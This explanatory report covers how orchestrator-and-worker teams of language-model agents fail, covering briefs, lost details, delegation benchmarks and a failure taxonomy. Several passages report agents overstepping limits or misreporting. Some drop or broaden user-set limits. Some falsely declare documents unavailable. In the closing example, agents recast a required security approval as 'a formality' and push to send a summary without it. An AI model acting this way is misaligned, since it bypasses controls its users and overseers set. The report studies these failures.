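# How orchestrator-and-worker teams of language-model agents fail, and how the failures are diagnosed

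## How an orchestrator directs workers

A large language model learns from vast quantities of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Developers increasingly run several of these models as a team. One model, the orchestrator, plans a task and hands parts of it to others, the workers, which search the web, read files or run code and send back what they found. Research assistants and programming tools both work this way. The model that writes the final answer has often never seen the source itself, a weakness that a single model working alone does not have.

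### Agents, contexts and messages

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as an AI system that interacts with an environment through observation and actions, often in pursuit of a specified goal. The agents in this report are language models with software around them. The model only produces output such as text, so to act it writes a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format, such as a request to open a web address. The surrounding software recognises the call, carries it out and returns a tool output, which may be page text, a table, a JSON record (data in named fields) or an error message. The model reads that output before writing its next step. The software developer Simon Willison highlights a definition from the AI company Anthropic, in which agents are language models "autonomously using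 tools in a loop".

The loop distinguishes an agent from a fixed pipeline, in which a programmer decides the order of model calls beforehand. An agent's model chooses the next action based on the last tool output, which lets the agent handle more varied tasks but makes it less predictable.

A model draws on two sources of information when it writes. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, including instructions, earlier messages and tool outputs. Its parametric knowledge, which researchers also call its memory or prior, is what it learned in training and can produce without looking anything up. Because this knowledge dates from training, it is often stale for figures that change every year.

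In a team, the orchestrator is the agent that plans the task, assigns parts of it and assembles the answer. A worker is an agent that receives one part, uses tools such as a browser, and reports back. The text that the orchestrator writes to assign a part is the brief, and the text that the worker returns is the report. (Companies and researchers also write "lead agent" or "main agent" for the orchestrator, and "subagent" or "delegate" for the worker.)

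The trace is the full record of a run, with every message, tool call and tool output. Zhang's (2026) survey of how developers train such teams, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, treats the trace as a graph. Each node is an event, which can be a decision by the orchestrator, the creation of a worker, a message, a tool call, a returned summary or a step that combines results. Links show which events depended on which, so a tool call, for example, is linked to the decision that authorised it. This helps with diagnosis because someone who finds a wrong number in the final answer can follow the links back to the events that produced it.

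### Why developers use teams

Anthropic's developer guide *Building multi-agent systems* recommends teams fairly sparingly. It favours them when parts of a task can run in parallel, when one part would fill the context with material the other parts do not need, or when the work needs more specialised tools and instructions than one agent can manage well.

Research is the task best suited to parallel work. One worker can look into market trends in Asia while another looks into Europe, and neither needs the other's findings. The gain is mostly in coverage, because a team can search more material than one agent could fit in its context. But the total computation grows so much that the team often takes longer than a single agent would.

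Separate contexts are useful because a context has a finite size and the quality of a model's output can fall as the context fills. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history is more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), nearly all of them irrelevant to the fault. If a worker reads the history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter, the orchestrator's context stays short. The worker is meant to leave out most of what it reads, in this case at least 95%, so much depends on what it chooses to pass on.

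Workers are specialised mainly by the tools they are given. In Anthropic's experience, agents with 20 or more tools often struggle to choose the right one. A worker with a short list of relevant tools makes fewer such mistakes, but the orchestrator must then choose the right worker for each subtask, and it can get that choice wrong too.

Teams typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because each agent needs its own context and the agents must write messages to one another. Anthropic describes developers who spent months on an elaborate team and then got equivalent results from one agent with better instructions.

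Teams had nonetheless become very large by 2026. Most of the academic systems in Zhang's survey run for 10 to 100 steps, but Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reported up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 model, then 300 workers and 4,000 steps for K2.6. Moonshot trained the K2.5 orchestrator to decide how many workers to start. At Anthropic, sixteen copies of its model Claude worked in parallel on a C compiler over roughly 2,000 sessions. OpenAI reported the largest team, announcing in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The work took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

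These counts don't indicate how the agents are organised. Some large groups have one orchestrator at the centre. In others, near-identical agents work side by side, or workers start workers of their own. Small teams with a simple hierarchy have become an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's Claude Science, for instance, has a coordinating agent that starts specialist workers for individual tasks and a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations, according to Research & Development World.

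### One task from question to answer

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A user asks how an airport's total passenger traffic changed from 2024 to 2025. The airport publishes this table on its website, in thousands of passengers:

| Year | Domestic | International | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15,700 | 25,500 | 41,200 |
| 2024 | 15,300 | 24,200 | 39,500 |

The right answer is a rise of 1.7 million passengers, or 4.3%. The language model behind the agents also has an older total for this airport, 35.0 million, stored in its weights.

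The orchestrator starts the cycle by making a plan, when its context contains little besides the user's question. It works out that the task requires the airport's total for each of the two years, then a subtraction and a percentage. It can do the arithmetic itself, but finding the totals requires a browser, so it assigns that part to a worker.

Next the orchestrator writes the brief. In a thorough brief, it would ask the worker to find the airport's own published traffic figures for 2024 and 2025, report the total of domestic and international passengers for each year, and state the unit and the page's address. In a hasty one, it might ask only for "the airport's latest passenger numbers".

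The worker now runs its own loop of tool calls. It first calls a search tool with a query and gets back a list of results. It then makes another call to open the airport's statistics page, and the page's text, including the table, enters its context. If the page fails to load, the worker gets an error message instead and must try another route or report the failure. Once it has the figures, the worker stops calling tools and writes its report, which gives 41.2 million passengers in 2025 and 39.5 million in 2024 and cites the airport's annual traffic table. Even in this short report, the worker has converted thousands to millions and left out four of the table's six figures.

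With the report in its context, the orchestrator updates its plan. The report contains both totals, so the orchestrator can calculate the answer straight away. The difference between 41.2 and 39.5 is 1.7, which is 4.3% of 39.5. If the report had covered only one year, the orchestrator would have written another brief and repeated the cycle. Bigger tasks take many cycles, often with several workers at once.

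### Magentic-One

Magentic-One, an open-source team of agents built at Microsoft Research, shows what the planning and updating involve (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). Its scores are now dated. The better of its two versions answered 38% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and calculating, and on which people scored 92%. By February 2026 a newer orchestrator-and-worker system, AOrchestra, had reached 80% on GAIA's public validation questions, which are a different set from the test questions. Magentic-One is still useful to study because the paper sets out the whole control procedure, down to the questions that the orchestrator must answer at every step.

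The Orchestrator directs four workers: a WebSurfer, which operates a browser; a FileSurfer, which reads documents; a Coder, which writes programs; and a ComputerTerminal, which runs them. The ComputerTerminal contains no language model. In the standard version, the Orchestrator and the other three workers use OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The Orchestrator works in two nested loops and keeps a written record for each. The outer loop maintains the task ledger. When the Orchestrator receives a task, it fills this ledger with the facts that the user has given or that it has verified, the facts to look up, the facts to derive by reasoning or calculation, and educated guesses. For the airport, the two yearly totals would go under facts to look up, the percentage under facts to derive, and the 35.0 million under educated guesses. Fourney and colleagues created that last heading so that the Orchestrator could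 record what it remembers in a guarded form, for use when the team gets stuck or runs out of time. The outer loop revises the guesses as new information comes in. Only the ledger's wording separates the guesses from the facts, so no mechanism prevents a guess from ending up in the answer.

Below the facts, the Orchestrator writes a plan in ordinary language that lists the steps in order and names an agent for each. The plan guides the Orchestrator and the other agents, but they don't have to follow it exactly. Whenever the Orchestrator revises the plan, all the agents clear their contexts and start afresh.

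The inner loop then runs the task one step at a time. At each step the Orchestrator fills in the progress ledger by answering five questions:

- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team looping or repeating itself?
- Is it making forward progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction or question should that agent receive?

The Orchestrator's answer to the last question is the worker's brief. A counter goes up whenever the Orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress. While the count is two or below, it carries on with the next instruction. Once the count exceeds two, the Orchestrator leaves the inner loop, writes down what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger, revises the plan and starts again. The threshold lets the team recover from small errors without abandoning a sound plan. A version with a simple orchestrator and no ledgers did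 31% worse on GAIA's validation questions.

This mechanism is good at detecting when a team is stuck, but it can miss a wrong number that doesn't stall the team. If the WebSurfer wrongly returned 25.5 million as the airport's total for 2025, the Orchestrator could truthfully record forward progress and leave the counter unchanged, because none of the five questions is about whether a figure matches its source page.

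The WebSurfer's briefs are unusually small. It turns each request into a single browser action, such as a search, a click or a scroll, then reports the new state of the page with a screenshot and a written description. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, where the expert knows what to do but must rely on the caller to act and describe the screen. Finding the airport's table might take three requests, to search, open the statistics page and scroll down, with a report after each.

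The one important exception to this step-by-step relay is that the WebSurfer can read a whole document to summarise it or answer a question about it. The Orchestrator then doesn't have to send repeated requests to scroll, but it receives an answer about a document it has not read itself.

The loops end when the Orchestrator judges the task complete or the team hits a limit on time or attempts. The Orchestrator then reviews the full transcript and the ledger and gives a final answer or its best guess. Because the transcripts are long, Fourney and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort them by causes of failure.

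### What each agent has in front of it

Magentic-One's Orchestrator gets a comparatively rich view, with screenshots along the way and a transcript to review at the end. Many designs give it less. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, which introduced the newer system mentioned above, describe any agent by four components:

$$\Phi = (I, C, T, M)$$

Here *I* is the instruction, which states the objective and the criteria for success; *C* is the context that the orchestrator selects for this subtask; *T* is the set of tools; and *M* is the underlying model. To delegate, the orchestrator fills in all four, and the software creates a worker to match. The worker's output depends on *I* and *C*, which together form the brief, and otherwise only on what its model learned in training and what its tools return. If the user's question specified total traffic and the orchestrator left the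 word "total" out of both *I* and *C*, the worker cannot recover it.

AOrchestra also restricts the orchestrator, which can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer, so it cannot open the airport's page to check. The worker typically returns a short summary of the result, any relevant files or references, and error messages if something failed.

A worker usually sees only its brief, and the orchestrator usually sees only the worker's report, though some designs enforce this more strictly than others. Reid and colleagues point out that because workers generally can't see the full task, a poor decision by the orchestrator about how to divide it affects every worker downstream. An orchestrator that has only the report also can't tell a correct figure, such as 41.2 million, from a misreading that the worker states just as fluently.

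The airport task can therefore fail because of a poorly written brief, a misread table, or a wrong choice between the figure on the page and the one in memory.

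## Instructions that leave out what the worker needs

The hasty brief in the airport example asked for "the airport's latest passenger numbers". That is clear enough to the orchestrator, because its context also contains the user's question, which shows that "numbers" means total traffic for both 2024 and 2025. The worker has only the brief. It could reasonably report 41.2 million for 2025 and nothing for 2024, or 25.5 million international passengers, or last month's count from a press release.

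The orchestrator has trouble noticing the omission because it still has the user's question in its context when it rereads its brief, and it fills the gap from there. A better check would be to show the brief to a model with an otherwise empty context and ask that model what it would look up.

Short requests usually depend on details the speaker leaves out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which implies limits on size, price and delivery time that an agent may ignore if it takes the words literally. In a team, the user may have stated those limits earlier, in a conversation the worker never sees.

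A capable worker can guess some of what a brief leaves out. If the brief mentions only passenger numbers, the worker would probably choose the total rather than the international figure. But no worker can guess arbitrary details, such as an order number or the field name a program expects.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) gives a first-hand account of these problems in a commercial research tool. At first, the tool's orchestrator wrote short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". ZenML's summary of the account, *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, reports that such briefs led to duplicated work and gaps. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, one worker looked into the 2021 shortage while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025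 supply chains.

The phrase fits at least two situations four years apart, and a worker can't tell from it what the other workers are doing. Duplication is especially likely when the workers are copies of one model. In its 2026 experiments, Anthropic found that agents with the same model and similar contexts tend to act alike. When 30 agents began building a game at once, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their code branch. Three workers that receive the same four words about semiconductors will probably run similar searches too.

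Even specific briefs can overlap or leave a period that none of them covers, so the orchestrator has to plan them together. For the semiconductor question, it might give one worker the causes of the 2021 shortage, another the state of supply in 2025, and a third the changes manufacturers made in between.

Willison quotes passages about other mistakes the early system made. Its orchestrator started 50 workers for simple queries, and agents searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic corrected these behaviours mainly by rewriting the prompts.

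The finished system, with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers, beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Better briefs may have contributed, but the team also used far more tokens, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, according to ZenML. Anthropic's account is good evidence that vague briefs cause problems, but it doesn't show how much they reduce accuracy.

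### The parts of a brief

Anthropic concluded that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Slides from UT Austin that draw on Anthropic's account present these as a contract with four fields, with a budget and a stopping rule listed under boundaries. The stopping rule should be a separate field, because omitting it causes a distinct kind of failure.

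The objective is the question the worker has to answer, with a definition of any ambiguous term. Without a precise objective, the worker may correctly answer a related question instead. Stating the purpose also helps, because a worker told that the user wants to compare two years has a reason to check that both figures count passengers the same way.

A worker given no guidance on sources tends to rely on whatever a search engine ranks highly. In the airport case, that might be a travel site repeating a total that is several years old. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to attract search traffic, over authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped.

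The output format determines how much detail the report keeps. If the worker rounds the two airport totals to 41 million and 40 million, the orchestrator will calculate a rise of 2.5% instead of 4.3% and won't be able to spot the error. Some software lets the orchestrator attach a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields the report must contain. The documentation for Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, advises developers to require only the fields they will read. If a report doesn't fit the schema, Hermes passes on the raw text with a warning, so the team doesn't have to repeat a task that may have taken an hour.

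Boundaries define what the worker should leave alone. In the sample brief in the UT Austin slides, a worker has to find out why a PDF schedule is out of date, but may not edit files, search the whole home directory or redesign the software that builds the PDF. Without such limits, a worker might change something it was only supposed to investigate, or work on another worker's part of the task.

A stopping rule defines when the worker has succeeded and when it should give up. The worker in the UT Austin example should stop once it has one testable cause, or after 12 minutes. Without a rule, a worker may keep searching for a page that does not exist, or settle for a substitute, such as a forecast for 2025 when the airport has not yet published the actual figure.

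With all five parts in place, the airport brief could read:

> Find the total number of passengers at Airport X in 2024 and in 2025 (calendar years). "Total" means domestic plus international. The totals are for calculating the change between the two years. Use the airport's own published statistics. If they are unavailable, use the national aviation authority's figures and say so. For each year, return the figure exactly as printed, its unit, its row and column headings, and the address of the page. Do not calculate the change, estimate a missing figure or research other airports. Stop when you have both totals, or after opening 15 pages. If a total is missing, report which one and where you looked.

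This is about 110 words instead of five, which is still little next to the web pages that the worker will read.

### Information the orchestrator had but did not pass on

An orchestrator can write a poor brief because it left out information or because it never had it. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) counts these cases separately. The benchmark tests how well models build software agents for businesses. The model under test receives a loose description of a job, such as checking contracts against company policy. It interviews a simulated customer, played by another language model, and then builds an agent to do the job.

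In the team version of the test, an orchestrator conducts the interview and a worker writes the code. The worker sees only two pieces of free text that the orchestrator writes, a task and a context. Each assignment starts a new conversation, but the worker's saved files remain.

The audit relied on whether a brief included the field name `file_data`, which the researchers could check automatically. Contracts and other attachments reach the finished program as records with three fields, and `file_data` is the one that contains the document itself. A program that looks for a different name will never open the document. The name is arbitrary, so although the orchestrator's instructions include it, the worker can reliably learn it only from the brief.

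In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 as orchestrator told the worker that "The document text is whatever is in the input". The worker's code then looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review. It still scored 0.37 out of 1, compared with 0.50 for another build in which the orchestrator told the worker to decode the file data. A moderate score can therefore hide a complete failure to read the input.

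Srivastava and colleagues examined all 292 builds that produced code, from seven models. They checked the attachment field and also the fields that the customer required in the program's responses, then sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | What happened | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off loss | The orchestrator had the name, but no brief contained it | 29 |
| Elicitation gap | The orchestrator never obtained the name | 19 |
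| Implementation error | A brief contained the name, but the worker still got it wrong | 6 |

Better briefs would help with the 29 hand-off losses, but the 19 elicitation gaps call for asking the customer better questions. Only the six implementation errors suggest a fault in the worker.

All 29 hand-off losses concerned `file_data`. They occurred in 9.9% of all builds and in 23% of the 126 builds whose tasks involved attachments. Contract review accounted for 24 of them in its 42 builds. Another attachment task, on customer calls, had one. Its specification mentions decoding `file_data`, whereas the contract review specification has no section on the interface. An orchestrator seems much more likely to pass on a detail that its own instructions present as part of the task.

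Stronger models lost the name less often. In 18 attachment builds per model, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 never lost it, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in four, and GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model, lost it in eight. The researchers also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their makers' own coding tools, where the agent that reads the specification also writes the code. All 54 of those attachment builds read the document.

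Contract-review builds with a hand-off loss averaged 0.18, against 0.44 for the others. Part of that difference is probably due to the models, since weaker ones lose the name more often and also write worse programs. The count of 29 is a lower bound, however, because the audit recorded an implementation error if the orchestrator passed on the name only after the worker had written the code. The audit also could not measure the loss of less structured information, such as a company's rules or a customer's answers.

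### How well current models delegate

Office work adds access restrictions to the problem. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments and gave them 300 tasks. An agent in IT cannot open the HR system, so if a task requires a change there, it has to write to the HR agent and include the information that agent needs to make the change. The company has no permanent orchestrator, so whichever agent hands on a subtask temporarily takes that role.

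For tasks that change company records, the researchers checked that the user's instructions contained every value the correct tool calls require. The team therefore has the information at the start, and its agents have to pass the right parts to the right colleague. Scoring uses the traces and the state of the databases before and after the task, so an agent gets no credit for only claiming to have done the work. Many models could perform the individual actions but succeeded markedly less often on whole tasks that required several hand-offs. Yu and colleagues list delegation and the transfer of context among the main weaknesses. They also warn that excessive or noisy context may mislead the next agent, so forwarding everything is not a safe default.

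Magentic-One's 31% drop without its ledgers does not measure the value of good instructions alone. The simple orchestrator used for comparison only chose which agent should act next, so it lacked the plan, progress checks and loop detection as well as explicit instructions to workers. A team that cannot detect loops may repeat a failed search until its time runs out, however good its instructions are. To isolate the effect of instructions, an experiment would have to change only the text that reaches the workers.

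*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the orchestrator as a whole. It compared ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds, including downloading files, searching the web and diagnosing software faults. Each orchestrator chose its workers from the same pool and could not use tools or answer the problems itself. Average scores ranged from 25.2 for Qwen3-30b-a3b to 50.5 for GPT-5.4, so the choice of orchestrator made a large difference.

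A language model also graded how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining results received the lowest grades overall. Assignment was the weak point on tasks that needed workers with different roles, such as fault diagnosis, where even GPT-5.4 scored only 10. But the assignment grade covers the choice of worker and role as well as the brief, so a low grade may not mean that the brief left out information.

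Orchestrators also struggle to judge when to delegate at all. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, collected 166 workplace tasks and marked 89 as worth delegating and 77 as jobs that one agent could do efficiently alone. They also wrote a reference plan for the delegation, with the subtasks, the type of worker for each, and the order. These are the results for five of the eight models:

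| Orchestrator | Failed to delegate when it should have | Delegated when it had no need to | Agreement with the reference plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% |

The last column combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of the orchestrator's delegated subtasks that match one in the reference plan. Recall, *R*, is the share of the plan's subtasks that the orchestrator delegated. The agreement score is their harmonic mean:

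$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

GLM-5.3 had a precision of 46.4% and a recall of 56.9%, for an F1 score of 51.1%, the highest of the eight. A model matches subtasks by sorting them into 24 types, so a subtask that sends a worker to look up the right kind of figure for the wrong year could still count as a match. The scores may therefore be too high for orchestrators that write careless briefs.

Ding and colleagues then put the reference plan into the prompt of one orchestrator, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and agreement rose to 92.5%. The team needed fewer consecutive steps than a single agent on the same tasks, but it succeeded about as often, and where it succeeded it cost roughly 3.2 times as much. Choosing the right subtasks and workers thus saved time in this test but did not improve accuracy.

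The researchers also compared each team run with a single-agent run on the same task. The team setting helped in 625 cases and hurt in 703. In 305 of the cases where it helped, the orchestrator solved the task without starting any workers, so delegation can't explain the improvement.

### Remedies and their costs

A template is the easiest remedy. It gives the orchestrator a heading for each part of the brief, and an empty heading is easier to notice than a missing sentence. But general advice is not enough. The orchestrator in AppSci-Bench had instructions to write clear, specific task descriptions and include relevant context, and it still dropped the field name in 29 builds. A more useful template would include a place for exact names, numbers and definitions, with an instruction to copy them word for word. The orchestrator would still have to identify which details the worker needs.

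Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the worker the interface specification as a file, so that it reads the same text as the orchestrator instead of a paraphrase that might omit a name. This suits information that exists before the run begins. It helps less with what the orchestrator learns during the run, such as a customer's answer in an interview, unless the orchestrator saves that to a file too.

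Developers can also pass the user's original request to every worker. In the airport example, this adds one sentence and restores the word "total". Workers can also check their instructions against the original in case a constraint weakened as agents restated it. The amount of extra reading depends on the length of the request and the size of the team. If the request comes with 2,000 tokens of earlier conversation, a team of 300 workers has to read an extra 600,000 tokens in total before starting work. A worker that sees the whole question may also try to answer all of it, so the brief still has to specify its part. In a company with access restrictions, the request may also contain information that some workers should not see.

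Another option is to let the worker ask questions. Each exchange takes time, though, and a system in which the worker receives one brief and returns one report doesn't allow questions. The worker must also realise that something is missing, which is hard when a request such as "the airport's latest passenger numbers" looks complete.

Orchestrators have similar trouble when they question users. The simulated customers in AppSci-Bench revealed details only when the model asked. In a task about sales records, for example, the model received the layout of the database but had to ask how the company defined date ranges and broke ties between categories. The best model, Opus 5, uncovered 65% of the requirements, while human participants uncovered 83%. Scores rose by 6.8 to 19.8 points in all four comparisons when the researchers gave Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 all the requirements at the start, but they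 did not test whether those gains exceeded the normal variation between builds.

Builds in which the model uncovered more requirements tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.34 within each task. But among models of similar ability, the relationship was weak and sometimes negative. Most of the overall correlation arises because stronger models both ask better questions and build better programs, so making a weak model ask more may not help much.

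Orchestrators can also learn from earlier runs. Gao and colleagues used language models to summarise past traces into workflows, practical tips and a profile of each worker model, and added these notes to the orchestrator's context. GPT-5.4's score on fault diagnosis rose from 10.0 to 16.4. Notes from its runs also improved four other orchestrators in 14 of 16 comparisons. The worker profiles contributed most. They might help an orchestrator judge how much detail its instructions need, but they also help it choose a better worker, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

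All these remedies add text to the orchestrator's context, including the briefs, which it has to write and which usually stay there for the rest of the run. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues that every token in that context competes for the model's attention. Garg still recommends explicit rules for when and how to delegate, though the argument rests on a single incident.

Longer briefs can also constrain a capable worker too tightly. The orchestrator writes its instructions before anyone has looked at the website, so any detailed advice on method is partly guesswork. If it tells the worker to read the 2025 row on the airport's statistics page, but the airport has moved its figures to an annual report, the worker may report failure. With a looser brief, the worker might have found the figures quickly.

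The evidence for this objection is indirect. Ding and colleagues tested a version of their team that had to consult a planning agent first. That version started workers in 61% of the tasks that needed none and did worse than a single agent on success, speed and cost. This is a warning about compulsory procedures, which differ from detailed briefs. In Anthropic's game-building experiments, neither prescribed roles nor an appointed chief executive made much difference. But those agents could use a shared forum to ask one another for anything their instructions lacked, which an isolated worker cannot do.

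For most tasks, it seems sensible to specify what the answer must contain but let the worker decide how to find it. The complete airport brief specifies the years, what "total" means and when to stop, because the worker cannot learn from the website what the user meant. It leaves the choice of searches to the worker, which will see the results. It also omits the figure of 35.0 million that the orchestrator's model produces from memory, since a worker given that figure might accept an outdated page that matches it.

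## Information altered or lost between agents

A brief can include everything the template requires and still misdirect the worker because the orchestrator has added something false. Suppose the orchestrator in the airport example wrongly assumes that the airport hasn't published its 2025 total yet, because its model's training ended early that year, so it asks the worker for "the 2025 forecast". The worker finds a forecast and reports it accurately, and the final answer compares a real figure with a predicted one. In the builds that Srivastava and colleagues audited, the worker failed because a name was missing from the brief.

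A worker's report can also change the meaning of its source. If the airport marks its 2025 total as provisional and the worker leaves that word out, the user will take the figure as final.

### Delegating simple factual questions

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested whether handing independent questions to workers gives more accurate answers than letting one agent look everything up. They built four datasets:

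- **Books:** the publication years of five books.
- **Nobel Prize:** the ages of a prize's winners when they received it.
- **GDP:** the growth rates of four countries in a given year, correct to within 0.1 percentage points.
- **Products:** the launch years of four products that won a design award.

Each dataset has an older part, with facts from 2014 to 2021, and a newer part, with facts from 2025 or 2026. The older facts predate the training cutoffs of all four models in the study, so a model may have learned them in training, but it has to look up the newer ones.

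The researchers compared four setups. In the first, a model answered without tools. In the second, a single agent could search the web and open pages. The other two used an orchestrator that had no web access and saw only each worker's final answer. It had to send every item to a worker under forced delegation, but under optional delegation it could skip the worker when it judged that it could answer from memory. The orchestrator and workers used the same model.

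| Setup | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Delegation made little difference on older facts but lowered scores by about ten points on newer ones. A shortage of searches is unlikely to explain the drop. For five books, the single agent could run 10 searches and open 15 pages, while a team could use twice as many in total, though each worker was limited to two searches and three pages.

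The averages hide large differences between models. These are the accuracies on newer books and newer GDP figures:

| Model | Books, single agent | Books, optional | Books, forced | GDP, single agent | GDP, optional | GDP, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 80% | 81% | 68% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 52% | 60% | 89% | 43% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 60% | 62% | 77% | 70% | 73% |
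| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70% | 56% | 65% | 39% | 39% | 44% |

GPT-5 was the strongest model on its own and lost the most from delegation. Qwen, the weakest, gained from forced delegation in six of its eight tests, by as much as 25 points on newer products. Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, better in 10 and the same in one.

The newer book set has only 20 prompts, so small differences mean little. But GPT-5's drop is too large to be noise, because the 95% confidence intervals are 80% to 100% for the single agent and 46% to 72% for forced delegation. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may delegate better. The study also didn't test teams that mix models.

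### Guesses that the worker takes as facts

The sample question from the book dataset asks for "the release year for each of the following" and then lists titles without identifying them as books. Orchestrators often added a type of work, such as a novel or a film, to their briefs. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 did this in up to 98% of its briefs on older books.

This was harmless or even useful for books the model knew, where 93% of the types that GPT-5 added were correct, but only 6% were correct for newer books. The single GPT-5 agent also added such details to its first search query, but 63% of its additions for newer books were correct.

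One prompt included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, asked its worker for the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The worker answered 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the user's question. Checking the worker's research would not have revealed the error, because the orchestrator had introduced it in the brief.

Splitting up the list probably makes this worse, because five titles together may look like a reading list, while one title alone could be a book, a film or a song. The orchestrators were also told to make each subproblem "self-contained", which encourages them to add identifying details. This helps when the details are right, but an orchestrator that doesn't recognise a title can only guess, and the brief doesn't show which details are guesses and which came from the user.

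A worker may keep the orchestrator's guess even when it sees evidence against it. GPT-5, the orchestrator, assumed that *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, was a film, and asked a worker for the year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The worker's search results pointed to the novel three times, but it still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave that as its answer. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that such guesses affect a single agent less because it can still see its earlier assumptions next to the search results.

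Banning guesses altogether would also do harm. When an orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, the detail helped the worker find the right book. A brief could keep the guess but label it as one: "The user gave only this title. It may be a novel, but check." Magentic-One's orchestrator already lists educated guesses under a separate heading in its notes, and its briefs could use the same heading.

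### Merged questions and shifted limits

Orchestrators sometimes put several subtasks into one brief. One worker in the study received five book titles, although it could run only two searches. gpt-oss-120b combined subtasks in 2.7% of its briefs under forced delegation and 4.5% under optional delegation, compared with 0.5% of the single agent's search queries. Claude and Qwen did so less often, so the practice can explain only a small part of the lost accuracy.

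A change in the limits of a task can be more serious, because the worker may then do something the user ruled out. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, include this problem in a taxonomy of 20 failure modes called A²-Failures. They derived it from more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents with private files had to work together. Seven of the modes concern what agents pass to one another or accept from one another:

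| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Scope distortion | A delegated task drops, narrows or broadens a limit, such as a price ceiling |
| Misdirected request | An agent asks a colleague to analyse material that only the asker has |
| Delegation without integration | An agent obtains an answer but doesn't use it or pass it on |
| Confident false missing | An agent declares a document unavailable, though a colleague it never asked has it |
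| Lineage discontinuity | Nobody can trace a final action back to the instruction that authorised it |
| No re-check | An agent never returns to the source to test a colleague's claim |
| Filing on unchecked corroboration | An agent treats a colleague's description of evidence as the evidence itself |

The agents in these runs work for different people or organisations, and some have opposing interests, such as a buyer and a seller. In an ordinary team, by contrast, the orchestrator and workers all serve one user. The legal and customer-service scenarios are most like an ordinary team, since a lead agent coordinates cooperative specialists. The taxonomy is good evidence that these failures occur, but the researchers don't claim to measure how often, partly because each model ran mostly in its own maker's software.

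An answer can get lost after the team has found it. In one trace, a coordinator handling a discount request asked a legal specialist whether an official review existed. One did, and it allowed the discount with a 12-month limit on price protection and a 7% cap on renewal increases. The coordinator never passed the review to the agent responsible for the customer record, so the record contained neither limit.

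A lead agent can create false agreement by asking specialists about material they don't have. In one legal case, the lead described a memo from its own files and asked a specialist to analyse it. The specialist replied that it had only a different document and answered from that. Other specialists worked from the lead's description without mentioning that they lacked the memo. The lead then receives its own assumptions back, reworded, and may count them as independent support.

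### Requirements that become optional

Agents can come to treat a firm requirement as optional even if every word about it is kept. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send a vendor a summary before a deadline. Security has to approve it first and hasn't. A reviewing agent notices this, but the message to the next agent describes the approval as "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

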